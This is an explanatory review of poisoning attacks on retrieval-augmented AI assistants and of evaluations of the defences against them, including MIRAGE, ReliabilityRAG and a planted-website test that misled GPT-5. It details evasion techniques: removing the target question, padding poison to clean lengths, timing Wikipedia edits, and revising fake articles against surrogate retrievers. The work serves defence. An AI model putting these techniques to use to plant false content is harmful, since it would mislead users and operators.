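Kumar and Sahaym built two simple detectors to test how well these cues alone identify poison. One looks for the target question in the document, and the other counts words. The question search caught all the retrieved poison on Natural Questions while blocking 2.5% of clean documents, and both detectors caught all of it on the medical corpus. Near-perfect results on such a test therefore don't show that a sophisticated filter does more than these two detectors. It may do more, but showing that requires a test without the cues.

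### Twenty-one published evaluations

Kumar and Sahaym checked the papers, code and released data behind 21 evaluations of poisoning defences.

| Poison used in the evaluation | Number |
|---|---|
| Verifiably contains the target question | 8 |
| Has a length or repetition cue instead | 5 |
| Contains neither the question nor such a cue | 2 |
| Could not be determined | 6 |

The first group includes the evaluations of TrustRAG, RAGDefender and TriShieldRAG. The second includes those of RobustRAG, RADAR and the attention filter from *Through the Stealth Lens*, which all repeat a false passage several times in one document. Another evaluation in this group used poisoned passages of 119 to 162 words and clean passages of exactly 100 words. Word count alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.999.

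Twelve evaluations report no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in deployment. This count depends partly on how one treats borderline cases such as RobustRAG, which does not classify passages. But for many detectors, a reader cannot tell how many legitimate documents the operator would lose to get the reported protection.

Three papers describe tests without the question, and two report that the filter stopped working. The third, on TrustRAG, describes removing the question by default, but Kumar and Sahaym found no code for this in the released attack. None of the three reports false-positive rates for the test.

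### How the RAGuard filter works

The RAGuard filter shows how much a detector can depend on the question. As *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* describes it, the filter retrieves 15 passages instead of 5, tests each one, and gives the generator the five highest-ranked passages that remain. It splits each passage into two halves and uses GPT-2 to measure how improbable each half is:

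f(R) = −(1/|R|) · Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here |R| is the number of words in the half, and p is the probability GPT-2 gives each word after reading the earlier ones. The result is the logarithm of the perplexity. The filter blocks a passage that fails any of three tests:

1. The gap, f(first half) − f(second half), is in the highest or lowest 2.5% of the gaps in a reference sample.
2. The larger of the two values is in the sample's highest 2.5%.
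3. The passage's similarity to the question is in the sample's highest 2.5%.

If the reference sample is clean, the four tails together should contain at most 10% of clean documents.

Suppose the reference sample gives a normal range of −1 to 1 for the gap, and upper limits of 5 for the larger value and 0.80 for similarity.

| Passage | First half | Second half | Gap | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
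| Clean | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.62 | Kept |
| Optimised tokens, then a false claim | 7.9 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 0.90 | Fails all three tests |
| Target question, then a false claim | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.88 | Fails on gap and similarity |
| False claim alone | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.74 | Kept |

The third and fourth passages make the same false claim. The pasted question makes the passage's halves differ in style and raises the passage's similarity to the question, so removing that question can get the passage past a defence.

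The original paper reports much better protection than this example suggests. Against PoisonedRAG, the RAGuard filter missed 4% of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions, 8% on MS-MARCO and 6% on HotpotQA, and blocked 3% to 10% of clean documents. It also missed less than 8% when GPT-4 or human writers rephrased the poisoned texts to avoid detection. But the paper does not say whether the rephrased texts still began with the target question, and Kumar and Sahaym found no released code that would show this.

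The method as published also has some problems. The reference sample is 1,000 random texts from the database being protected, which may already contain poison. This is a minor concern, because with 500 poisoned texts among 2.7 million, the sample would contain only 0.2 on average. The similarity test is a bigger concern. Nearly all of the top 15 results of a search will be more similar to the question than 97.5% of random texts, so the rule, taken literally, would block almost everything. The low reported false-positive rates suggest that the researchers did not apply it literally. Kumar and Sahaym avoid this problem by setting thresholds on up to 200 clean passages retrieved for 20 calibration questions. That comparison is more sensible, although it carries the same risk of contamination as the anchor sets used for outlier detection.

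The reported error rates are also hard to reconcile with the rule. On Natural Questions, a version using only the gap and similarity tests blocked 40% of clean documents, while the full filter, which adds a third test, blocked 3%. Under the rule, failing any one test is enough to block a document, so adding a test cannot reduce the number blocked.

The paper's theorem offers little reassurance either. It puts a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers:

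accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−ck), where c = ⅓ (½ − p)² p

Here k is the number of passages given to the generator, and p is the share of poison in the database multiplied by the chance that poison passes the filter. For five passages, this bound is at most 3% whatever the value of p. The derivation seems to multiply by p where it should divide. Even a corrected bound would assume that poison is as rare in the search results as in the database, but a targeted attack aims to make it common in the results.

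### Deleting the question

Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the RAGuard filter and tested it on PoisonedRAG's released Natural Questions texts, first with the target question in front of each text and then without it. Removing the question, with nothing else changed, lowered AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758 and raised the miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3%.

| Filter | Poison missed, with question | Poison missed, without | Clean blocked, with question | Clean blocked, without |
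|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard filter | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Search for the exact question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

A different threshold would not have made the RAGuard filter effective. Even at a false-positive rate of 5%, it missed 80% of the poisoned texts that did not contain the question.

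TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up much better because PoisonedRAG's five texts for each question remain similar to one another even after the question is removed. Neither defence could use that similarity to detect a lone poisoned document.

Removing the question also makes poisoned texts harder to retrieve. In this test, the share retrieved fell only from 99% to 93%, and the share both retrieved and missed by the RAGuard filter rose from about 19% to 71%. But the test corpus had only 24,295 documents. In the full Natural Questions corpus, Zou and colleagues found that the retriever failed to return about half of the poisoned texts that lacked the question. If the filter's miss rate stayed the same there, about 38% of the inserted texts would get through, still about twice the 19% measured with the question included.

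### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

After an attacker edits poisoned text, a detector may still rank it above clean text but score it too low to trigger the filter. Suppose five clean documents score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.15, and the filter blocks anything above 0.5. Four poisoned documents originally score above 0.9, but after editing they score 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The poisoned document still scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean document, so the AUROC is 0.95, but the filter now misses all four poisoned documents. A threshold of 0.08 would catch them and block one of the five clean documents, but an operator who had seen only the original poison would have no reason to choose that threshold.

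Kumar and Sahaym produced this failure by lengthening the medical poison until its word counts matched those of the clean documents. They trained their own classifier on features that included document length and the presence of the question. When they padded the poison with clean sentences whose words they had shuffled, the classifier's AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but its miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it would have missed 32%.

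The classifier had learned to treat short documents as poisoned and long ones as safe. Removing document length from its inputs reduced its miss rate on the same padded poison to about 3%.

They used shuffled words because ordinary sentences change more than a document's length. The table shows the difference this made.

| Filter | Poison missed, no padding | Padded with clean sentences | Padded with shuffled words |
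|---|---|---|---|
| Their own classifier | 0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| RAGuard filter | 0% | 51.9% | 0% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0% |

Fluent padding helped poison get past the RAGuard filter and the perplexity filter by making the average word more predictable. Padding with shuffled words made the average word less predictable and had the opposite effect, so the filters were not relying on length. Shuffled words help explain why a filter failed, but a real attacker would use ordinary sentences, and half of the poison padded that way got past the RAGuard filter.

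The effect of padding varies by corpus. It raised the miss rate of the researchers' classifier by 98 percentage points on medical text but only 1 point on financial text. Removing the question raised the miss rate by 1 point on medical text and 42 points on financial text. Testing only one of these changes could easily make a fragile detector appear robust.

Removing both cues from the medical poison reduced the classifier to chance (AUROC 0.503), so no threshold could separate poison from clean text. But the retriever then returned only 18% of the poison. A better attack changed only the target fact in a real passage and matched the passage's length to clean text. These passages resemble what a careful human attacker might write. On the medical corpus, the retriever returned 96% of them and the classifier missed them all.

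Obvious cues can also prevent a test from showing which rule an operator should use to choose a threshold. Kumar and Sahaym applied three such rules to 26 combinations of corpus and attack. In 12 of them, all three rules gave the same result for every document, usually because the scores were bunched near 0 and 1.

### What the audit assumes and how far its results reach

The audit itself assumes that the defender has an identity system that reliably records who supplied each document, reviewers who judge suspicious documents independently of the filter, and a calibration set that contains no poison. In the experiments, the source labels happened to identify the poisoned documents perfectly, so Kumar and Sahaym do not treat any result as evidence of detection if it used source trust.

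The audit also included one adaptive attack, against its own classifier. The attacker could submit up to 500 queries per document to learn whether it passed, and 97.7% of the retrieved poisoned documents passed. The same documents got past the rebuilt RAGuard filter 90% of the time, although they had not been tuned against it. The first stage of TrustRAG missed only 7% of them, but it also blocked almost half of the clean documents.

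The small retriever and the 40 test questions per corpus limit all of the audit's results, as they did for DRS. The corpora were also small, at about 21,000 to 34,000 documents, and the audit used no reranker. The researchers reimplemented seven of the published defences, though they also ran the released code for TrustRAG and RAGDefender. Apart from the PoisonedRAG texts for Natural Questions, they generated the poison from templates, which probably makes it easier to detect than an attacker's own writing. A conference rejected an earlier version of the work, and the researchers withdrew all its numerical results after finding faults in the code.

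The two cues poorly predict how an individual defence will respond. The predicted direction was wrong for 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence. Kumar and Sahaym claim only that the cues predict which corpora will produce near-perfect results, and they base this on four corpora. Containment was 1.00 in all four, so it cannot explain any difference between them. The experiment that deletes the question is much stronger evidence because it changes only one part of the test.

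### Seven defences against thirteen attacks

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, RAG Security Bench, runs many attacks under the same conditions. Its main tests use GPT-4o-mini as the generator, five retrieved passages and 100 target questions for each category of attack. The attacks include PoisonedRAG, the first version of CorruptRAG, and Phantom's trigger-word attack.

The defences include paraphrasing the user's question and filtering by perplexity or vector norm. InstructRAG prompts the generator to explain which passages support its answer, and AstuteRAG has it reconcile the passages with its own knowledge. The table gives the results on Natural Questions.

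| Defence | PoisonedRAG: attack success | Correct answers | CorruptRAG: attack success | Correct answers | Phantom: attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 89% | 6% | 0% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 25% | 96% | 0% | 30% | 69% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 39% | 53% | 46% | 0% | 98% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 25% | 43% | 14% | 84% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 39% | 59% | 35% | 0% | 95% |
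| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 90% | 6% | 4% | 96% |
| Norm filter | 61% | 27% | 90% | 7% | 3% | 96% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 3% | 70% | 0% | 82% |

The perplexity and norm filters did almost nothing against fluent poisoned text. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly eliminated refusals caused by two of the three jamming attacks, but did little against PoisonedRAG. A generator that refuses to answer under an ordinary instruction can evidently answer when told to reason more carefully, but a plausible false claim can still mislead it.

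TrustRAG kept attack success at or below 6% for all thirteen attacks on this dataset, but Zhang and colleagues still describe its protection as limited. TrustRAG's loss of accuracy supports that description better than the attack rates do. Phantom failed completely without a defence because the retriever returned none of its documents, so its results roughly show how each defence behaves when there is no attack. In that test, TrustRAG reduced correct answers from 99% to 82%, RobustRAG reduced them to 84%, and paraphrasing made the system refuse 30% of questions it had previously answered.

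CorruptRAG normally inserts one document per question, but the benchmark's retrieval scores are too high for a single document among five retrieved passages. The scores imply that Zhang and colleagues inserted about five, which gave TrustRAG's clustering a group to find. The 3% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well CorruptRAG works as designed.

The share of clean documents a defence blocks also varies between evaluations. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, TrustRAG blocked 55% of clean documents on Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack. In tests by Kumar and Sahaym, its first stage blocked about 15%. The two evaluations used different candidate passages and implementations, so neither figure is a fixed property of TrustRAG.

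### Answers that a defence prevents or introduces

The usual attack success rate does not show whether a defence made some answers worse. If a defence corrects 20 answers and spoils 20 others, the rate stays the same. An evaluation that covers only the questions on which the attack originally worked misses the 20 spoiled answers.

Dahal and Xiong therefore ran each question four times, with and without poison and with and without the defence, keeping the attacker's answer and the generator the same. They tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG's keyword method, and a prompt telling the generator to be wary of unreliable evidence. The table shows how many answers out of 100 contained the attacker's string and how many a language model judged to endorse it, with one poisoned passage per question.

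| Defence | HotpotQA: contains string | Endorses claim | Natural Questions: contains string | Endorses claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG, keyword method | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Warning prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

On Natural Questions, RobustRAG scores better than TrustRAG by string count but worse by endorsement. The warning prompt worsened results on every measure, so an instruction to be careful is not a safe default.

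Counting the answers that contain the attacker's string misses both the improvement and the damage TrustRAG caused on HotpotQA. The count stayed at 60 because 20 answers lost the string and 20 gained it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers. In 16 of the 20 that lost the string, the defence had stopped the generator from endorsing the false claim. Only 6 of the 20 that gained it were new endorsements, and the other 14 mentioned the claim while questioning or rejecting it.

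Comparing the increase caused by poison can be misleading too. The string count on poisoned HotpotQA searches was 60 both with and without TrustRAG, but TrustRAG raised the count on clean searches from 17 to 29. Poisoning therefore added fewer cases with TrustRAG (60 − 29 = 31) than without a defence (60 − 17 = 43) only because TrustRAG did worse on clean searches. Its long answers, with a median of 171 words on a separate set of clean questions, may explain some of the extra mentions.

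The endorsement measure also has weaknesses. The judge and human reviewers agreed on 69 of 100 answers, counting uncertain judgements as disagreements. When both gave a definite yes or no, they agreed on 64 of 69. The judge was much less useful for checking whether TrustRAG preserved correct answers, since it gave no definite judgement on 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions. The tests also used versions of the defences adapted to a common system, not the exact originals.

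Even the way answers are recorded can make a defence appear successful. An early version of the software saved only the first line of each RobustRAG answer. On HotpotQA, this gave string counts of 23 with one poisoned passage and 26 with five, compared with 60 and 91 for the complete answers.

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system refuse to answer when the retrieval scores look unusual. They set the thresholds on 500 clean questions, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. One of these detectors is the one mentioned earlier that stopped working on HotpotQA when five passages were poisoned instead of one. It measures gaps between the scores, and its threshold was the same in both cases.

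In this case the ranking failed along with the threshold. AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46, and even at a 20% false positive rate the detector would have caught at most 4 of the 96 attacks. One poisoned passage scores well above its clean neighbours, but five poisoned passages all score highly and leave no unusual gap. A detector based on the lowest score in the retrieved set had an AUROC of 0.000 with five poisoned passages, because it treated low minimums as suspicious and a set full of poison has an unusually high one. A test that flagged both unusually low and unusually high minimums might have caught this attack, but the defender would have had to choose it before seeing the poison.

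Catching most of the poisoned passages may not be enough to stop an attack. With five poisoned passages on HotpotQA, at least one could produce the attacker's string by itself in each of the 96 cases where the attack succeeded. A filter that removes four of the five has a miss rate of 20%, but the remaining passage may still change the answer.

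## Deployment on the open web: a search assistant

Assistants such as ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews answer questions from live web pages. Their corpus is whatever people have published, so an attacker can add to it without breaking into anything, by putting up a page and waiting for a search engine to index it. The motive may be commercial. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which text planted on product pages changed how language models ranked those products or their competitors.

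### Two kinds of operator

A search firm that builds an assistant on its own index controls how it ranks pages. A smaller developer may buy results from that firm and receive only a ranked list of links with short excerpts, so the two can use quite different defences.

| What a defence may need | Firm with its own index | Developer who buys results |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, gradients or retraining | Available for the ranking models it runs | Only through a surrogate retriever |
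| Several embeddings per page, as in RAGPart | Possible but expensive | Not possible |
| Text of the returned pages | Available | Often an excerpt, unless the developer downloads the page |
| Signs that a page is reliable | Links, site history, ranking scores | Usually just the order of the results |
| A limit of one page per website | Possible | Possible, if it buys enough results |

Access to the embedding model's weights is less useful here than in the earlier experiments. A web search engine ranks pages by links and other signals as well as similarity of meaning, so the model's gradients may not explain why a page ranked highly. Scale also matters, because storing one 768-entry vector for each of 10 billion pages takes about 31 terabytes, and RAGPart's ten indexes would take about 307 terabytes.

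The developer can still run any defence that works on the returned text, including the clustering filters and RobustRAG. But those defences depend on a limit to how many of the results are poisoned, and the developer has no control over the search engine that determines that number.

### Why the web has no clean reference set

A firm could vet some websites, such as those of health agencies and established newspapers, and use their pages as a reference for detecting outliers. Those pages would cover drug doses well and local plumbers badly, so the detector would block many legitimate pages about plumbers.

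Vetting also covers only the version of a page that was checked. The owner can publish a harmless article, wait for it to pass, and replace it the next day. The operator could answer from the stored copy it checked, but it would then miss later updates, such as new opening hours. If it downloads the page again when a user asks, it has to repeat the check while the user waits. A web server can also send one text to a search engine's crawler and another to everyone else, so the operator may have checked a text that readers never see.

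New subjects are harder still. In the first hour after a plane crash, there may be no trustworthy pages about it for comparison, and an attacker who publishes early could supply much of the available text.

### Wikipedia as a partly trusted source

Wikipedia falls between a vetted collection and the open web. Anyone can edit most articles, but volunteers and automated tools undo bad edits, and the public history keeps earlier versions. An operator can therefore choose which version to trust, which is rarely possible with an ordinary website.

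A Wikipedia article that is almost always accurate can still be wrong at a moment the attacker chooses. Suppose an article receives one bad edit every 100 days, and editors remove each one after an hour on average. The article is wrong for one hour in 2,400, or about 0.04% of the time, so a copy made at a random moment would almost certainly be sound. But if the attacker knows when the operator makes its copy and edits the article five minutes beforehand, the edit has a 92% chance of still being there, assuming removal times follow an exponential distribution. If it is, the bad text stays in the operator's copy until the operator makes a new one, even though editors soon remove it from Wikipedia.

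An operator can make this harder by copying articles at unannounced times, or by accepting only text that has survived for, say, a week. The waiting period works better against conspicuous vandalism, which many people have had a chance to remove, than against a small change to a date in an article that hardly anyone reads. It also excludes the past week's edits, so the copy is no help with breaking news.

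If an assistant reads the live Wikipedia article, the attacker doesn't have to predict when the article will be copied, and every user who asks before the false text is corrected may get it. False claims may also reach Wikipedia from elsewhere on the open web, because an editor may cite a planted news article in good faith.

### How ReliabilityRAG works

ReliabilityRAG does not require a clean corpus. It assumes that an attacker controls only a few pages and that getting a false page to the top of the search results is harder than getting one in lower down. The attacker may write anything on the pages they control, including instructions to the generator. The defence needs only the ranked pages, so a developer who buys search results can use it.

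It takes the following steps:

1. The generator answers the question from each page separately. In the experiments, it could reply "I don't know", and the defence dropped those pages.
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies pairs of statements as agreeing, contradicting or neither, compares every pair of answers. If it gives a probability of contradiction of at least 0.5, the two pages conflict.
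3. The defence finds the largest set of pages in which no two conflict. Mathematicians call this a maximum independent set.
4. If several sets are equally large, it compares their page ranks in order and picks the set with the higher-ranked pages.
5. The generator answers again from the full text of the chosen pages.

Finding the largest set takes exponential time in general, but checking all the subsets of 20 pages takes milliseconds. The model calls take longer, and with ten pages the defence makes 11 generator calls and up to 45 comparisons.

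In the following examples, all the true answers agree with one another and conflict with all the false ones, which also agree.

| Answers in rank order | Largest consistent sets | Pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 (true) |
| False, true, true, false | 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 (false) |
| False, true, true, true | 2, 3 and 4 | 2, 3 and 4 (true) |
| True, false, false | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 (false) |

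As the last row shows, rank only breaks ties, so two false pages near the bottom of the results can outvote a true one at the top.

ReliabilityRAG treats agreement among pages as a sign of truth. By contrast, the token-influence detector of Chen and colleagues raises an alarm when the same influential words recur across pages. At one setting, about 40% of its false alarms came from clean pages where the recurring words matched the correct answer.

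ReliabilityRAG passes the full text to the generator, so it can write longer answers than RobustRAG, which passes on only keywords. But an attacker may be able to exploit this with a page that gives the right answer when the generator reads it alone, yet contains text that discredits the other pages when the generator reads them all together.

### What the guarantee covers

If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, and true and false answers always conflicted, the largest set would be exactly the clean pages whenever they formed a majority. With an imperfect checker, by the theorem, the chance of keeping any poisoned page falls exponentially as k grows, provided that at most a fifth of the k relevant pages are poisoned.

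The checker's error rates also have to be low. Let m be the number of clean pages, and μ a constant between 0 and ½. The rate of false conflicts between clean pages must be below μ/m. The rate of missed conflicts between clean and poisoned pages must be below roughly

((1 − μ)m − 1) / (2.72m)

With ten pages, two of them poisoned, m is 8. The false-conflict rate must therefore be below 6.25% even at the most favourable value of μ, and the missed-conflict rate below about 14%. With 20 pages and the same share of them poisoned, the limit on the false-conflict rate drops to about 3%.

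The NLI model that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. These figures cover all three labels and don't translate directly into the two error rates, but they suggest that the conditions could fail in practice. The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent, but an attacker who finds a wording that the checker misjudges can copy it onto every page. Shen and colleagues point out that if the true answer is A and the false one is B, the checker rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting A.

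Simulations gave more favourable results than the theorem. With false conflicts in 5% of pairs and missed conflicts in 20% or 40%, the largest set rarely contained poison until about three of ten pages, or seven of twenty, were poisoned. The simulations too assumed independent errors.

A shortage of relevant pages may be the greater problem. In the web results used in the experiments, only 26% of the pages per RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word, and 31% for Natural Questions. Ten results might therefore include three useful pages. One poisoned page added to those three would make up a quarter of the group, already more than a fifth.

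### How rank affected the results

Shen and colleagues placed one poisoned page first or last among ten results. The table averages their results for Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o mini. A language model judged the answers and scored the biographies out of 100.

| Task | Defence | No attack | Poison ranked first | Poison ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | None | 68% | 46% | 38% |
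| | RobustRAG | 64% | 60% | 61% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 72% | 69% | 71% |
| Natural Questions | None | 60% | 54% | 49% |
| | RobustRAG | 53% | 51% | 52% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 62% | 59% | 61% |
| Biographies | None | 76 | 68 | 52 |
| | RobustRAG | 59 | 56 | 58 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 72 | 72 |

ReliabilityRAG lost little accuracy under attack and, on average, none without one. Its advantage over RobustRAG was greatest on the biographies.

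It is less clear how much of this protection came from detecting contradictions. In a separate test with planted instructions, Shen and colleagues reversed half of the checker's verdicts at random, which made them uninformative. Mistral still answered 51% to 55% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 60% to 68% with the working checker and 12% to 49% with no defence. Dropping pages that don't answer the question and reading fewer pages at once may account for much of the protection.

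Kumar and Sahaym found two weaknesses in this evaluation. The poisoned text repeated its false passage ten times for questions and three times for biographies, and Shen and colleagues reported no false-positive rate. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the consistency filter, it blocked 42% of clean documents. That rate comes from their own version and corpora, and the clean documents that the filter drops may be redundant. Their version also took 7.3 seconds per question on an ordinary processor, a delay that a search assistant would struggle to add to every answer.

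For longer lists of results, a second version of ReliabilityRAG samples pages by rank. It draws 20 pairs from 50 pages, generates an answer from each pair, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. Each page has 90% of the weight of the one above it, so the first page has about 10% of the total weight and the last has 0.06%. When Mistral was the model, an attack using a page with planted instructions succeeded on about 22% of RealtimeQA questions if the page ranked first and 1% if it ranked last. With the page ranked first, the attack succeeded more often than against RobustRAG.

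The sampling version kept reasonable accuracy when the attacker controlled 20 of the 50 pages. This result is weaker than it sounds, because those were the 20 lowest-ranked pages. Together they have less than 4% of the weight, while the top five have 41%.

Shen and colleagues calculate that sampling gives a robust answer at least 97.9% of the time when poison has a tenth of the weight, assuming the final step can withstand poison in up to half of the sampled pairs. If it can withstand poison in only a fifth of them, which is the limit in the theorem for an imperfect checker, the same formula guarantees a robust answer just 0.4% of the time.

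### Where the ranking comes from

Search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation of their results, which is a reason to trust highly ranked pages. But attackers have the same goal as search-optimisation businesses, and some of those businesses succeed. Rank also reflects a page's relevance as much as its honesty, so a new website may reach the top without any manipulation when the question is obscure and few pages compete.

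Shen and colleagues collected results from Google, but the excerpts were often cut short, so they reordered the results with mxbai-rerank-large-v2, a reranking model. They then placed the poison at chosen positions. The experiments show what happens when a poisoned page has a given rank, but they did not test how hard it is for an attacker to obtain that rank in a search engine.

Adding a reranker could therefore weaken the signal the defence needs. The search engine may rank an unknown site eighth because few other sites link to it, and the reranker may move it to first because its text fits the question. Keeping the search engine's original order for the tie-break would avoid this.

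### An attack without the user's question

*PoisonedRAG* assumes the attacker knows the exact question, which is unrealistic for a public search assistant. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who doesn't know the question, the corpus, the retriever or the generator, and can add only one document. The attacker starts from a genuine document and chooses a fact in it to falsify.

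A language model first writes questions about that fact in the style of six kinds of user, such as a novice, a critic and an expert. It then works one question of each kind into the prose of a false version of the fact. Finally, it revises the text repeatedly, using an open retriever and an open generator to estimate whether the target system will retrieve the document and use its false claim in an answer. The finished document is fluent and does not begin with a pasted question.

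The tests covered biomedical papers (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and news events (TiEBe), with 1,000 trials on each. The attacker never saw the test questions. The target system retrieved five documents with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and answered with GPT-4o mini.

Chen and colleagues' success rates appear to count only trials in which the retriever returned the poisoned text, so the overall rates below are the reported success rates multiplied by the reported retrieval rates. In the harder variant, the attacker falsifies facts throughout a document instead of one chosen fact. PoisonedRAG also had to use the invented questions.

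| Dataset | Attacker's target | Poison retrieved | Misled when retrieved | Misled overall | PoisonedRAG overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | One fact | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% | 39.2% |
| FinQA | One fact | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 83.3% |
| TiEBe | One fact | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 54.3% |
| BioASQ | Whole document | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% | 8.5% |
| FinQA | Whole document | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% | 16.8% |
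| TiEBe | Whole document | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 11.8% |

An attacker's ignorance of a question's wording evidently protects a system much less than ignorance of which fact the question concerns. In the one-fact tests, the attacker had picked the fact that the hidden question was about, and the invented questions closely resembled the hidden one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82. An attacker who wants to change what assistants say about a particular company is in that position, while one who wants to mislead people about medicine in general is closer to the whole-document case.

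The collections were also tiny compared with the web. BioASQ had about 40,000 documents, TiEBe 3,100 and FinQA 2,100, and the main tests had one correct source document for each question. When Chen and colleagues added four more documents with the correct answer to BioASQ, the success rate for retrieved poison fell from 78% to 63%. As with PoisonedRAG, subjects with many correct pages should be harder to poison.

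### How MIRAGE fared against defences

Chen and colleagues conclude that retrieving more documents gives limited protection, since on BioASQ it reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 63% in trials where the poison was retrieved. Over all trials, however, it gave no protection, because the larger set also included the poison more often, which cancelled out the benefit of diluting it.

| Change to the system, BioASQ, one fact | Poison retrieved | Misled when retrieved | Misled overall |
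|---|---|---|---|
| None (five documents) | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| Ten documents | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| Twenty documents | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |
| Embedding search combined with keyword search | 73.8% | 77.1% | 56.9% |
| Reranker added | 72.6% | 78.0% | 56.6% |
| User's question paraphrased | 74.3% | 75.1% | 55.8% |
| Retrieved documents paraphrased | 75.7% | 74.4% | 56.3% |
| Generator warned about suspicious text | 75.7% | 73.1% | 55.3% |

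No change reduced the overall rate by more than four percentage points. The reranker result matters for ReliabilityRAG because it shows that a document written without access to the target system can stay in the results after they are reordered by relevance. It doesn't show how the document would rank in an engine that also uses links and site history.

The poisoned documents had about the same perplexity as ordinary ones. GPT-4o mini, asked to pick out poisoned documents, found 2.6% of them and flagged no clean ones. It found only 1.1% of the PoisonedRAG texts, so a plain false passage was enough to evade this check without MIRAGE's revisions.

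Chen and colleagues did not test MIRAGE against TrustRAG, RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG. The main tests would be difficult for all three, since the retrieved set might contain one true document, one false one and three that don't address the question. In ReliabilityRAG, the true and false documents would then tie, and it would keep whichever ranked higher. With five correct documents in the collection, the true answer could have more support than the false one if the retriever returned enough of them.

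### Two planted pages and GPT-5

Chen and colleagues also tested their pages on a commercial assistant, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode with web search. They built a website called "Global Policy Wire" and published false articles on it. They added its address to the pool of candidate pages instead of waiting for the site to rank, so the test measures whether the model believed the page once it was available.

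One article on the planted site said a set of US sanctions rested on the power to refuse visas, but the Treasury's page described freezing assets. GPT-5 had access to the Treasury's page but repeated the false legal basis and cited the planted site alongside reputable ones.

The other article concerned a plane crash in Pennsylvania. Reuters had reported five injured passengers. The planted page claimed that two pedestrians were injured but nobody on board was, and it cited a nonexistent press release from the aviation regulator. GPT-5 detected the conflict but favoured the planted page because it appeared to quote official sources. The model suggested that the differences might reflect early accounts that had since changed.

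Chen and colleagues took the site down afterwards and report no response from OpenAI. Two chosen examples can't establish how often such a page would work, but they show that a model can detect a contradiction and still resolve it wrongly by accepting a citation without opening it.

A consistency filter would probably handle the crash better than the sanctions. If several news sites independently reported five injured passengers, the planted account would contradict all of them and the filter would remove it. The sanctions article is harder to exclude because a government can both freeze someone's assets and refuse them a visa. An NLI model could reasonably find no contradiction between the two answers, and both pages would reach the generator.

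## Deployment inside a company: a knowledge base with a hosted embedding model

A company's internal assistant might search staff wikis, support tickets, shared files and supplier documents. Unlike the operator of a web search assistant, the company holds the whole corpus and decides who can write to it. It can also record who wrote each document, which may be easier than judging whether the document is true. But many employees can edit the wiki, and customers and suppliers write some of the other documents.

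Suppose an accounts clerk asks the assistant which bank account to use when paying a supplier. An attacker needs only one document that gives a different account number and reaches the generator. The supplier's real details may also appear in only one document, so correct passages may not outnumber the false one.

### A demonstration on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin's SPARK Lab demonstrated such an attack, which they called ConfusedPilot, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant that answers questions from a company's own files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning*, the attack requires only basic access. The Stack describes the researchers' scenario, in which an employee puts documents on the company drive that contain false information or text meant to control Copilot's behaviour.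 The employee can change what Copilot retrieves for a colleague's question, but not the question itself.

SecureWorld reports that an attacker can poison the corpus with any account that can save documents where the assistant indexes them, and that the effects can continue after someone deletes the malicious text. One likely reason is that the index or a cache still holds a copy. When the company deletes a file from the shared drive, it therefore also has to remove the file's chunks from the vector database.

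SPARK Lab mainly blames badly configured access controls, not a flaw specific to Copilot, and observed the same problem in systems that used Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the attack at the DEF CON security conference. The demonstration shows that an insider can mislead colleagues this way, but it doesn't show how often an attempt would succeed.

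### Hosted and self-hosted retrievers

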